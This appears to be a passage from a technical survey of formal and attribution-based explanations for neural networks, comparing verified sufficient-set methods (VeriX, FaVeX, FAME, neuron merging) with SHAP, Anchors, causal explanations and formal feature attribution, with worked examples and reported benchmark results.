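### Why exact Shapley values are hard

A ReLU network can compute any logical formula. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and ReLU(1 − a) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Combining such neurons gives a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false.

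SHAP scores for such a network show how many inputs make the formula true. The earlier classifier with three yes/no features had scores of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/24. These add up to 5/8, which is the prediction minus the average output. The prediction was 1, so the average output is 3/8, and three of the eight possible inputs make the formula true. A fast exact method for SHAP scores on ReLU networks could therefore count the solutions of any formula, which is a #P-hard problem.

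Some models have enough structure that a program can compute their Shapley values without listing every group of features. In a linear model, the SHAP score of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, if the features are independent. In a network that adds up a separate subnetwork for each feature, the score is the subnetwork's output minus its average output. A decision tree's output is a sum with one term per leaf (an end point of the tree), and each term depends only on the features tested on the path to that leaf. A program can compute the Shapley values of each term by keeping totals for each group size, then add them up. For an ordinary deep network with more than about 25 features, the practical choice is to estimate the scores by sampling or with an approximation such as DeepSHAP.

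### Why sufficient sets are hard

Checking a single set of features is hard for a related reason. Suppose a network computes a Boolean formula that is false for the input we want to explain. If no features are fixed, a counterexample exists exactly when some input makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is a standard NP-complete problem.

Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample to sufficiency, so deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is a co-NP problem. There is no known form of proof of sufficiency that is always short and quick to check.

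The deletion algorithm needs one such query per feature to find a subset-minimal explanation. Finding a smallest explanation is harder because it requires choosing a set of features and checking that the prediction holds for every input that shares their values. No efficient algorithm is known for this, even if NP-complete problems could be solved instantly.

Allowing exceptions doesn't generally make small explanations easy to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a probabilistic explanation within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. This holds for neural networks even if the data consist of a single example. They also prove that a simple algorithm can find a subset-minimal global explanation in polynomial time for a fixed dataset, but such an explanation covers predictions only on average.

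### How a verifier searches

Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes in detail. The verifier first computes bounds on the network's output. If these rule out a change of prediction, the query is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU neuron and considers the cases where it is on and off separately. It also searches directly for a counterexample by adjusting the input, as an attacker would.

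For example, suppose both features in the running example can take any value from 0 to 1, and we want to know whether the output −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2·ReLU(x2 − 2x1) can exceed 2. The second term is at most 3/2 and the ReLU is at most 1, so a simple upper limit is −1/2 + 3/2 + 2 = 3. This limit is too loose to answer the question because it uses x1 = 1 in one term and x1 = 0 in another.

Splitting the neuron into its off and on cases removes the inconsistency. If the neuron is off, the output is −1/2 + (3/2)x1, which is at most 1. If it is on, the output is −1/2 − (5/2)x1 + 2x2, which is at most 3/2. The output therefore never exceeds 2.

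The number of cases can double at each split, and a network with many neurons can need many splits, so practical verifiers stop after a time limit. A query can then end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. If there is no answer, the deletion algorithm keeps the feature.

### Fewer queries

VeriX, the method of Wu and colleagues, computes distance-restricted explanations of image networks. It tests the pixels one at a time, starting with those to which the output is least sensitive, since these are the most likely to be unnecessary. Its successor, VeriX+, uses binary search. It checks whether a batch of pixels can vary together without changing the prediction, and if the verifier can't prove this, it splits the batch in half and tests each part. A single successful query can show that hundreds of pixels are unnecessary.

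VeriX+ also changed the order in which pixels are checked. It ranks each pixel by how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel varied. De Palma and colleagues compared the two orders on a network with 100 hidden neurons that classifies traffic signs. The average explanation contained 852 pixels with the VeriX order and 290 with the VeriX+ order. Both sets of explanations are sufficient, so the difference comes only from the order.

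De Palma and colleagues' own method, FaVeX, adds three ways to save time:

- It starts with binary search, but once a query about a single pixel fails, it tries all the remaining pixels one at a time.
- It saves the verifier's on/off splits and reuses them in the next query, which usually differs by only one pixel.
- It looks for a new counterexample near the most promising input from the previous search, changing only the pixel it has just added.

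De Palma and colleagues ran all three search strategies with the same verifier and the same pixel order. The table shows averages over 100 test images for small networks with two hidden layers. The digits come from MNIST and the photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Distances are fractions of a pixel's full range.

| Hidden neurons | Images | Distance | Pixels in explanation | One at a time, as in VeriX | Binary search, as in VeriX+ | FaVeX |
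|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | Photographs | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

The faster search for counterexamples brought the largest gain. For traffic signs on the larger network, reusing the splits cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds, the new search then cut it to 55, and switching to single pixels cut it to 30. On much larger networks, reusing splits helped little or not at all, and binary search was often slower than testing pixels one at a time. Explanations for these networks contain so many pixels that few large batches can vary safely.

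#### Freeing a batch with one calculation

*FAME* frees many features at once without choosing an order for them. It can't do this by testing each feature separately, because features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. For the pit viper, changing either the tail or the venom alone preserves the prediction, but changing both alters it.

The method instead limits the combined effect of the freed features. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper limit on that class's score minus the predicted class's score. The prediction is safe as long as every one of these limits stays at or below zero. At the original input, each limit is below zero by some margin, and freeing a feature reduces that margin by at most a known amount.

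In an example from the paper, the room is 10 for one rival class and 20 for another. Feature 1 uses at most 2 of the first and 8 of the second, feature 2 uses at most 7 and 4, and feature 3 uses at most 3 and 3. A simple rule finds the largest share of either class's room that each feature could use, then picks the features with the smallest shares first. It picks feature 3, with a share of 0.3 (3 of 10), and then feature 1, with 0.4 (8 of 20). Together they use at most 5 and 11, so both can vary. Adding feature 2 would bring the first total to 12, which is more than 10, so this calculation doesn't show that feature 2 can vary too.

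The limits are tighter when few features can vary at once. The program therefore computes them for a restricted number of changing features, frees a batch of features, and repeats the calculation. It then tests the remaining features one by one, using only these fast limits. A final run of VeriX+ with an exact verifier can remove any remaining unnecessary features.

The table compares this with VeriX+ alone on four small networks, with distances of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Each entry gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

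| Network | VeriX+ alone | Batches, minimality unproven | Batches followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

On three of the networks, the batch method's explanations are smaller than those from VeriX+ even before the final run, which is possible because a subset-minimal explanation need not be the smallest possible. On the fully connected network for traffic signs, the batch method's explanations are larger, so the paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations is too strong.

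#### Guarding against one class

A user can also save queries by asking for a narrower guarantee. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. The user of its method, ViTaX, names a dangerous class, and ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect the choice between that class and the predicted one. Binary search then finds how many features, counted from the top of the ranking, can vary within the chosen distance without the dangerous class outscoring the predicted one. For 784 pixels this takes about ten queries.

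The result is almost the reverse of an abductive explanation, because it identifies features that can change safely while all the others stay fixed. It also does not rule out the prediction changing to a third class.

### A smaller network

Verification also takes less computation if the network has fewer neurons. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave similarly over the region being checked. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

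If the ranges overlap, the verifier looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program undoes some of the merging and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time until it settles the query or restores the whole network.

A network with three features and three hidden neurons illustrates this. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. The ranges below apply when the other features vary between 0 and 1.

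| Fixed features | Version of the network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Original | 15–22 | 46–55 | Sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | All hidden neurons merged | 12–28 | 31–59 | Sufficient |
| 3 | All hidden neurons merged | 4–28 | 17–59 | Undecided |
| 3 | Two hidden neurons merged | 8–22 | 37–55 | Sufficient |

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on three image networks. The digit network has seven layers of 200 neurons, and the photograph and traffic sign networks are convolutional. The distance was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for photographs, because small input changes easily altered the photograph network's predictions. Merging reduced the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for photographs and 56% for traffic signs.

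With a time limit, merging also produced shorter explanations, because the program processed more pixels before stopping. After 100 seconds, the average explanation of a digit contained 204 pixels with merging and 409 without. For photographs, the averages were 308 and 449 after 1,000 seconds, and for traffic signs, 231 and 502 after 10,000 seconds. If the program runs out of time, its explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

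The order in which the program tried the pixels also affected the length of the explanations. In a separate test on digits, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the program tried the least sensitive pixels first, 176 when it ordered them by Shapley values, and 231 when it kept the image's original order. Attribution scores can therefore help a logic-based method find a shorter explanation, and a poor score can't invalidate the guarantee.

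### When the verifier runs out of time

De Palma and colleagues' largest network has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17 million parameters (connection weights and biases). It comes from research on certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. An ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard search on this network found no counterexamples. It kept every pixel in the explanation because the verifier ran out of time. The explanation was therefore sufficient, but it didn't show which of its pixels mattered.

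FaVeX therefore offers another kind of explanation, which divides the features into three groups:

- Invariant features can all vary together without changing the prediction, and the verifier has proved it.
- Unknown features are those for which the verifier ran out of time.
- Counterfactual features are those for which it found a counterexample.

The explanation consists of the unknown and counterfactual features. The search changes mainly by leaving unknown features free in later queries instead of fixing them, which gives the verifier a larger region in which to find counterexamples. The table shows averages over ten test images for a three-layer network and three for the seven-layer one.

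| Network | Images | Distance | Search | Counterfactual pixels | Unknown pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Digits | 0.25 | Standard | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| 3 layers | Digits | 0.25 | Three-way | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 3 layers | Photographs | 8/255 | Standard | 0 | 461 | 150 min |
| 3 layers | Photographs | 8/255 | Three-way | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 7 layers | Digits | 0.25 | Standard | 0 | 452 | 239 min |
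| 7 layers | Digits | 0.25 | Three-way | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 7 layers | Photographs | 16/255 | Standard | 0 | 731 | 425 min |
| 7 layers | Photographs | 16/255 | Three-way | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The three-way search is faster and gives more detail, but it doesn't prove that its explanations are minimal. A counterexample for a counterfactual feature may work only because unknown features changed too. In an example from De Palma and colleagues, a breast-cancer classifier with nine features, the standard search proves that features 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient. The three-way search returns features 6, 7, 8 and 9 and counts feature 8 as counterfactual, although the standard search has shown that it can vary safely. This result also violates their definition, which requires that the verifier can't prove any feature in the explanation safe to add to the invariant ones. A "counterfactual" feature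 is therefore one that can alter the prediction as part of some change, but a sufficient set may still exclude it.

*FAME* also gives up proven minimality on its largest network, a small residual network (one in which some connections skip layers) trained on CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial examples. It has five convolutional layers and several thousand neurons, far fewer than De Palma and colleagues' largest. At a distance of 2/255, VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory. A single round of batch freeing released only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the limits were too loose. Repeating the calculation with tighter limits released 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

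The paper also gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which is lower than the average before the last stage. That stage can only free more pixels, so the two averages may come from different sets of images. With either average, the explanation still contains more than half of the image's pixels, and some of them may be unnecessary.

### Subsets without proof

Anchors searches for a rule under which the prediction stays the same as long as certain features keep their values. It estimates how often a rule holds by sampling altered versions of the input, and returns one that appears to hold often enough. SIS (sufficient input subsets) also searches for a small set of features that is sufficient for the prediction, but does not prove that the set is sufficient.

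Bassan and colleagues computed explanations with both tools for 100 images per dataset and checked whether each explanation was sufficient. The table shows the share that were sufficient and the average time per image.

| Method | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verified, original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
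| Verified, with merging | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The failures of Anchors and SIS are striking because the sufficiency test allows only tiny changes, at most 1% of a pixel's range for digits and traffic signs and 0.1% for photographs. But a single adversarial example makes a set insufficient. Anchors aims for rules that usually hold under its own alterations, so a rule can meet that aim and still fail this test.

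For traffic signs, proof took nearly three hours per image, about 70,000 times as long as Anchors. That could be acceptable for a safety audit of a few important cases, but not for explaining every decision as a system makes it. On digits, SIS took longer than the verified method with merging, so leaving out the proof doesn't always save time.

Bassan and colleagues also compared the explanations with the marked positions of the traffic signs. About 93% of the pixels in the verified explanations lay on the sign, against 60% for Anchors. This fits the expectation that a good network uses the sign, but the sufficiency test is better evidence because a network might rely on the background.

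### Causal explanations

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, argue that explanations computed without access to a network's formula can still have the formal properties of logic-based explanations. Their definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which defines causes by what would have happened if certain events had been different. Here, each event is a pixel being visible or masked.

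In its simplest form, a causal explanation is a minimal set of pixels from which the network still predicts the original class when all the others are masked. A stricter version requires the class to stay the same in every context from a chosen set, where a context specifies the values of the other pixels. Kelly and Chockler prove that if the chosen set includes every possible context, causal and abductive explanations are the same.

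That proof doesn't apply to the explanations their program computes. The program ranks the pixels by an estimate of their causal influence, then selects them in that order. At each step it classifies two images, one with only the selected pixels kept and the rest set to zero, and one with only the selected pixels set to zero. It stops when the first image gets the original class with enough confidence and the second gets a different class. The program checks only this short series of masked images, so it doesn't test what happens when the unselected pixels take other values.

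In one example, the explanation for a photograph of a ladybird is a small set of its pixels. Shown alone on a blank background, they are enough for the network to predict "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the prediction to a young newt. The new image still contains every pixel in the explanation, so those pixels do not guarantee the prediction.

The weaker check makes the method fast enough for much larger networks. It took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a standard image network, and about 16 seconds on Swin_t, a network that uses attention. The sets that sufficed on a blank background contained about 4% of the image on average, but the program needed about 53% to reproduce the network's original confidence as well.

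Logic-based methods can explain some image classifiers, as the verified explanations of small convolutional networks show. The main obstacle is the time that verification takes as networks grow. Kelly and Chockler therefore go too far when they say that logic-based explanations don't suit image classifiers because computing them effectively requires a linear or monotonic model (one whose output never falls when a feature rises). Their own causal explanations are also hard to compute exactly. They prove that deciding whether a set is a causal explanation is co-NP-complete, and their program is fast because it approximates.

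### The distance to language models

De Palma and colleagues estimate that a verified explanation takes on the order of an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when training has made the networks easier to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is almost 6,000 times as large as their seven-layer network. The computing time would probably increase by a larger factor, because the number of cases a verifier may have to consider can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

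Architecture is a problem as well as size. De Palma and colleagues' experiments use ReLU networks without attention, in which every neuron is linear once the verifier fixes it as on or off. Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, so fixing which neurons are on doesn't make a language model linear. De Palma and colleagues expect that explaining other architectures at scale will first require better verifiers.

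Text also makes it harder to say what an explanation should guarantee, because a word can't change slightly. Bassan and colleagues avoided this problem in a small test on medical safety questions by changing each sentence's numerical embedding instead of its words. Their method took 0.66 seconds and fixed about seven features on average. Those features are coordinates of the embedding, so the explanation doesn't identify any words. To guarantee an explanation in terms of words, a verifier would have to cover every combination of replacements for the tokens that aren't fixed, drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Current verifiers can't do this for a large language model, although gradient methods and sampled Shapley values can score its tokens.

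## Weights, ranked lists and subsets: what each output tells a reader

Suppose a network consists of a single unit that scores loan applicants on three yes/no features:

score = 0.6x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3.

It approves an application if the score is at least 0.75. The table lists all eight possible applicants.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Approved |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Approved |
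| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Refused |
| 0 | Not both 1 | Not both 1 | 0 to 0.3 | Refused |

The network therefore approves anyone who has feature 1 and at least one of the other two. The decision to be explained is its approval of the applicant (1, 1, 1). The gradient of the score is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), which ranks the features in the order 1, 2, 3. The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the contrastive ones are {1} and {2, 3}.

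### Weights: size and sign

All three weights are positive, so each feature raises the score. Because this score is linear, the weights give the exact effect of even large changes. Losing feature 2 lowers the applicant's score by 0.3 points. In a deep network, the gradient is guaranteed to be accurate only for very small changes.

Different methods can give the same feature different weights. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), integrated gradients are also (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the SHAP scores are half as large, (0.3, 0.15, 0.1), because they divide the difference between this input's score and the average score of 0.55. So a weight of 0.3 could belong to feature 1 or feature 2, depending on the method. Practitioners seem to know this. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed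 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods, and 24 of them thought that weights from different methods can't be compared directly.

The weights also leave out the threshold. If the network approved any score of at least 0.55, feature 1 alone would be sufficient. If it required a score of 1, the applicant would need all three features. The gradient is the same in each case. Someone who knows the threshold can work out which sets of features are sufficient. This applicant has 0.35 points to spare, so they can lose feature 2 or feature 3 but not both. This calculation works only because the effects of the features add up, which they generally don't in a deep network.

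The weights also depend on whether they explain the score or the decision. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the SHAP weights are 11/24 for feature 1 and 1/12 for each of the others. Features 2 and 3 now tie because either can replace the other in the decision, although feature 2 adds more to the score.

### Ranked lists: order without distances

A ranking keeps only the order of the weights. If three features have weights of 0.6, 0.59 and 0.01, the ranking doesn't show that the first two are almost equal and the third hardly matters. A ranking by absolute value also hides which features count against the prediction.

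People still rely on rankings. Camburu points out that a Shapley value is hard to interpret because it is an average over many groups of features, so readers may just look at which features score highest and at their signs. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 21 of whom called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information". They typically looked at the top five to ten.

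Keeping only the first k features of a ranking gives a subset, but that subset is not guaranteed to be sufficient. In the loan example, k = 1 gives {1}, which is not sufficient because the network refuses the applicant (1, 0, 0). Setting k = 2 gives {1, 2}, which is sufficient, but the ranking does not show that two features are needed. A ranking can also place an insufficient feature ahead of a sufficient one. In the running example with two features, SHAP ranks x2 first, so k = 1 gives {2}, but only x1 is sufficient on its own.

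A verifier can supply the guarantee of sufficiency that a ranked list lacks. It can add features from the top of the list until it proves that they are sufficient for the prediction, and then check whether each one can be removed without losing that guarantee.

### Subsets: sufficiency without degrees

A reader may conclude from the verified subset {1, 2} that the network approves every applicant with features 1 and 2, whatever the value of feature 3. The reader can't conclude that feature 3 is irrelevant, since {1, 3} is also an explanation, or that losing feature 2 would lead to a refusal, since the score would still be 0.8. The reader needs the contrastive explanations to find out what would change the decision, which is losing either feature 1 or both features 2 and 3.

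*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a single subset leaves out even more. A model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For someone who meets all these conditions, the abductive explanations are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. An applicant who sees only the first cannot tell that their credit score alone would have been enough.

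A subset also leaves out how close the decision was. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that two inputs covered by the same abductive explanation can get the same class with very different confidence. The explanation {1, 3} covers both the applicant, who scores 1.1, and another who scores 0.8, only 0.05 above the threshold.

For some models, both weights and subsets can mislead readers. Camburu describes a hypothetical model that rates a beer by adding up its scores for appearance, smell and taste. It gives the review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" a rating of 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. Deleting every word except "amazing" and "appearance" leaves the rating unchanged, so those two words are a minimal sufficient subset, but they don't show that the smell and taste scores cancelled out. They are sufficient only when the other words are deleted, whereas an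 abductive explanation would also have to hold when those words are replaced. The Shapley values include the words missing from the subset, but they give "appearance" 0.12 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats all three aspects alike.

### Turning subsets into scores

Listing every abductive explanation avoids an arbitrary choice, but the list may be too long to read. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, summarise it by counting. The formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature is

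FFA(i) = (number of abductive explanations that contain i) / (number of abductive explanations).

In the loan example, feature 1 occurs in both explanations and the other two features each occur in one, so the scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. A score of 1 means exactly that the feature is necessary, and a score of 0 means exactly that it is irrelevant.

The scores in between are harder to interpret. If a prediction has the explanations {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each of the four features scores 1/2. The explanations {1, 3} and {2, 4} would give the same scores, so the scores don't show whether features 1 and 2 are sufficient together. Counting also ignores the size of the explanations. Yu and colleagues therefore define a weighted version that splits one point equally among the features in each explanation, then averages over the explanations.

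Biradar and colleagues propose three scores for a feature, the first two from the study of voting power. The Holler–Packel index is the number of explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index adds up 1/|S| over those explanations, where |S| is the number of features in explanation S. The responsibility index is 1/|S| for the smallest explanation that contains the feature. The table gives these scores and the corrected SHAP scores (the Shapley values of sufficiency) for the three-feature scorer and the four-feature model.

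| Score | Three-feature scorer (1, 2, 3) | Four-feature model (age, purpose, credit, balance) |
|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Holler–Packel | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value of sufficiency | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/12, 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 |

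The simple counts treat age as equal to the credit score, although age is sufficient only together with the loan's purpose. The responsibility index takes such differences into account, but in the three-feature scorer it doesn't distinguish feature 1, which the applicant needs, from features that can replace each other.

#### The axioms behind the counts

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three indices is the only one with a certain set of properties. All three give interchangeable features the same score and irrelevant features a score of 0. The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices also satisfy minimal monotonicity, which means that a feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it and can't fall if the feature gains explanations while keeping the ones it had. The Deegan–Packel scores add up to the number of explanations, while the Holler–Packel scores add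 up to the combined size of all the explanations.

Scores that always add up to 1 would be easier to read as shares, but Biradar and colleagues prove that such scores cannot also have all three of the other properties. For example, if a model's only explanation is {1}, feature 1 must score 1. If another model's explanations are {1} and {2}, symmetry requires features 1 and 2 to score 1/2 each. But {1} is the only explanation containing feature 1 in both models, so minimal monotonicity requires feature 1 to have the same score in both.

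Weighted FFA adds up to 1, so it must violate minimal monotonicity. Biradar and colleagues say that FFA and weighted FFA correspond exactly to the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices. Each score gives the same ranking as its index for any one prediction, but dividing by the number of explanations changes how scores compare between predictions.

#### Does counting treat features fairly?

A feature's FFA score depends on how the data describe the input, although *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls FFA an "unbiased" measure of a feature's influence. Suppose feature 4 always equals feature 3, as when a table records the same income in two currencies, and a new network approves anyone with feature 1 and at least one of features 2, 3 and 4. The new network makes the same decision as the original for every real applicant, but there are now three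 abductive explanations, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, so the score of feature 2 falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. They compare explanations by coverage, the set of inputs each explains. If features 3 and 4 must be equal, the explanations {1, 3} and {1, 4} cover the same inputs, so one of them is redundant.

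#### Computing and testing the counts

Exact FFA can be very hard to compute, because finding out whether a score is above 0 already requires deciding whether the feature is relevant. Yu and colleagues use a search that a user can stop at any time. It alternates between the two kinds of explanation, as it would for the three-feature scorer:

1. The program checks whether the decision can change when nothing changes. It can't, so all three features together are sufficient, and the deletion algorithm reduces them to {1, 2}.
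2. A contrastive explanation must share a feature with {1, 2}. The program tries {1}, finds that the applicant would be refused, and records {1}.
3. It tries {2}. Changing this feature alone doesn't alter the decision, so the other two are sufficient, and the program records {1, 3}.
4. The only remaining candidate is {2, 3}, which is contrastive. The search is complete.

A user who stopped after the first step would get scores of 1, 1 and 0 and wrongly conclude that feature 3 is irrelevant. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) uses the same kind of search, collecting explanations as long as time and memory allow.

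Yu and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They explained boosted trees trained on images of 10 by 10 pixels, for which the program could find every explanation. On the three sets of images, SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.48 with exact FFA. Approximating FFA with ten seconds of search gave 0.49 to 0.58, and 20 minutes gave 0.80 to 0.92. On 11 tabular datasets, SHAP's correlation with exact FFA ranged from −0.39 to 0.27. As with nuSHAP, these differences count against SHAP only if sufficiency is the right standard. The models were also not deep networks.

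A test by Biradar and colleagues doesn't depend on that standard, because they knew what the model used. They built a classifier to fool explainers, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants. It predicted from race alone for inputs that looked real, and from two unrelated features for inputs that looked artificial. In the version built to fool LIME, race never appeared among LIME's top three features. In the version built to fool SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants. The three indices ranked it first for 84.5% to 94.6%, including ties. The ties matter for the responsibility index, which also ranked each unrelated feature first about 60% of the time. Counting explanations works here because changing race alone usually changes the prediction, which puts race in every abductive explanation.

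### Ranges and regions

Inflated explanations, which give ranges instead of exact values, cover more inputs, but the ranges depend on an arbitrary choice of which feature the program widens first. Suppose the scorer's three features can take any value from 0 to 1. The explanation {1, 2} then requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. If x2 stays at 1, x1 can fall to 0.75, and if x1 stays at 1, x2 can fall to 0.5. Both can't fall that far together, because the score could then be as low as 0.6.

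A condition that links the features avoids this choice. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, compare the possibilities on a network with three features that range from 0 to 4. Its two hidden neurons are

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) and h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3),

and it predicts class 1 if h1 is at least 4·h2. The input (1, 1, 3) is in class 1, since h1 = 5 and h2 = 0.

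| Explanation | Condition | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| Ranges | x1 from 1 to 4 and x3 from 3 to 4 | 19% |
| Region | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% |

The last condition is sufficient because x2 is at most 4, so h2 must be 0 whenever x1 + x3 is at least 4. Unlike the other two, it also shows that a high x1 can make up for a low x3. A reader still can't conclude that inputs outside the region belong to another class, since (1, 4, 2.5) is outside it and is in class 1.

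Programs can derive such regions by Craig interpolation. The solver first proves that the original input can't belong to another class. An algorithm then extracts from the proof a broader condition on the features that still rules out every other class. This needs one query instead of the deletion algorithm's one per feature, but the query becomes very slow for networks with many layers.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, speed up the search by using each neuron's state at the original input. They fix some neurons as on or off, and for others they set which state the solver tries first. Fixing more neurons makes the search faster but can shrink the region. The program chooses the neurons by following the gradient from the input towards another class and tracking how their activity changes. On handwritten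 digits and traffic signs, the method was much faster than VeriX and an earlier interpolation method, especially on deeper networks, and its explanations covered more inputs.

The drawback is that the formulas remain "large and complex", which makes them hard to read, and the paper relies on separate tools to turn them into pictures. For the loan scorer, the region that covers every approved applicant is 0.6x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3 ≥ 0.75, which is the model itself. That is a perfect explanation of a three-feature scorer, but the equivalent for a deep network would be as hard to understand as the network.

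### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They usually said methods disagreed when the top features, or the order or signs of those features, differed. Krishna and colleagues used these criteria to define six measures of disagreement.

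Two rankings of the loan features show how the measures work. The gradient ranks the features 1, 2, 3. FFA ties features 2 and 3, so software could list the three as 1, 3, 2.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 1 (k = 3) |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists put in the same place | 1/3 (k = 3) |
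| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1 (k = 3) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same place and sign | 1/3 (k = 3) |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings | 1/2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

The rank agreement of 1/3 comes entirely from how the software broke a tie.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed. The disagreement can't be due to too few samples, because the team ran each method until its results settled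 and computed the Shapley values from all 128 combinations of features.

Agreement on the top five features was higher, but this measure is hard to interpret when the dataset has only seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random sets would average 0.71.

For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

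Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanation methods disagree because complex models may be harder to explain correctly, so the methods make different mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers another reason, which is that the methods use different baselines, paths and value functions. On this view, which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Disagreement between two methods therefore does not show that either has failed.

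#### Disagreement between models

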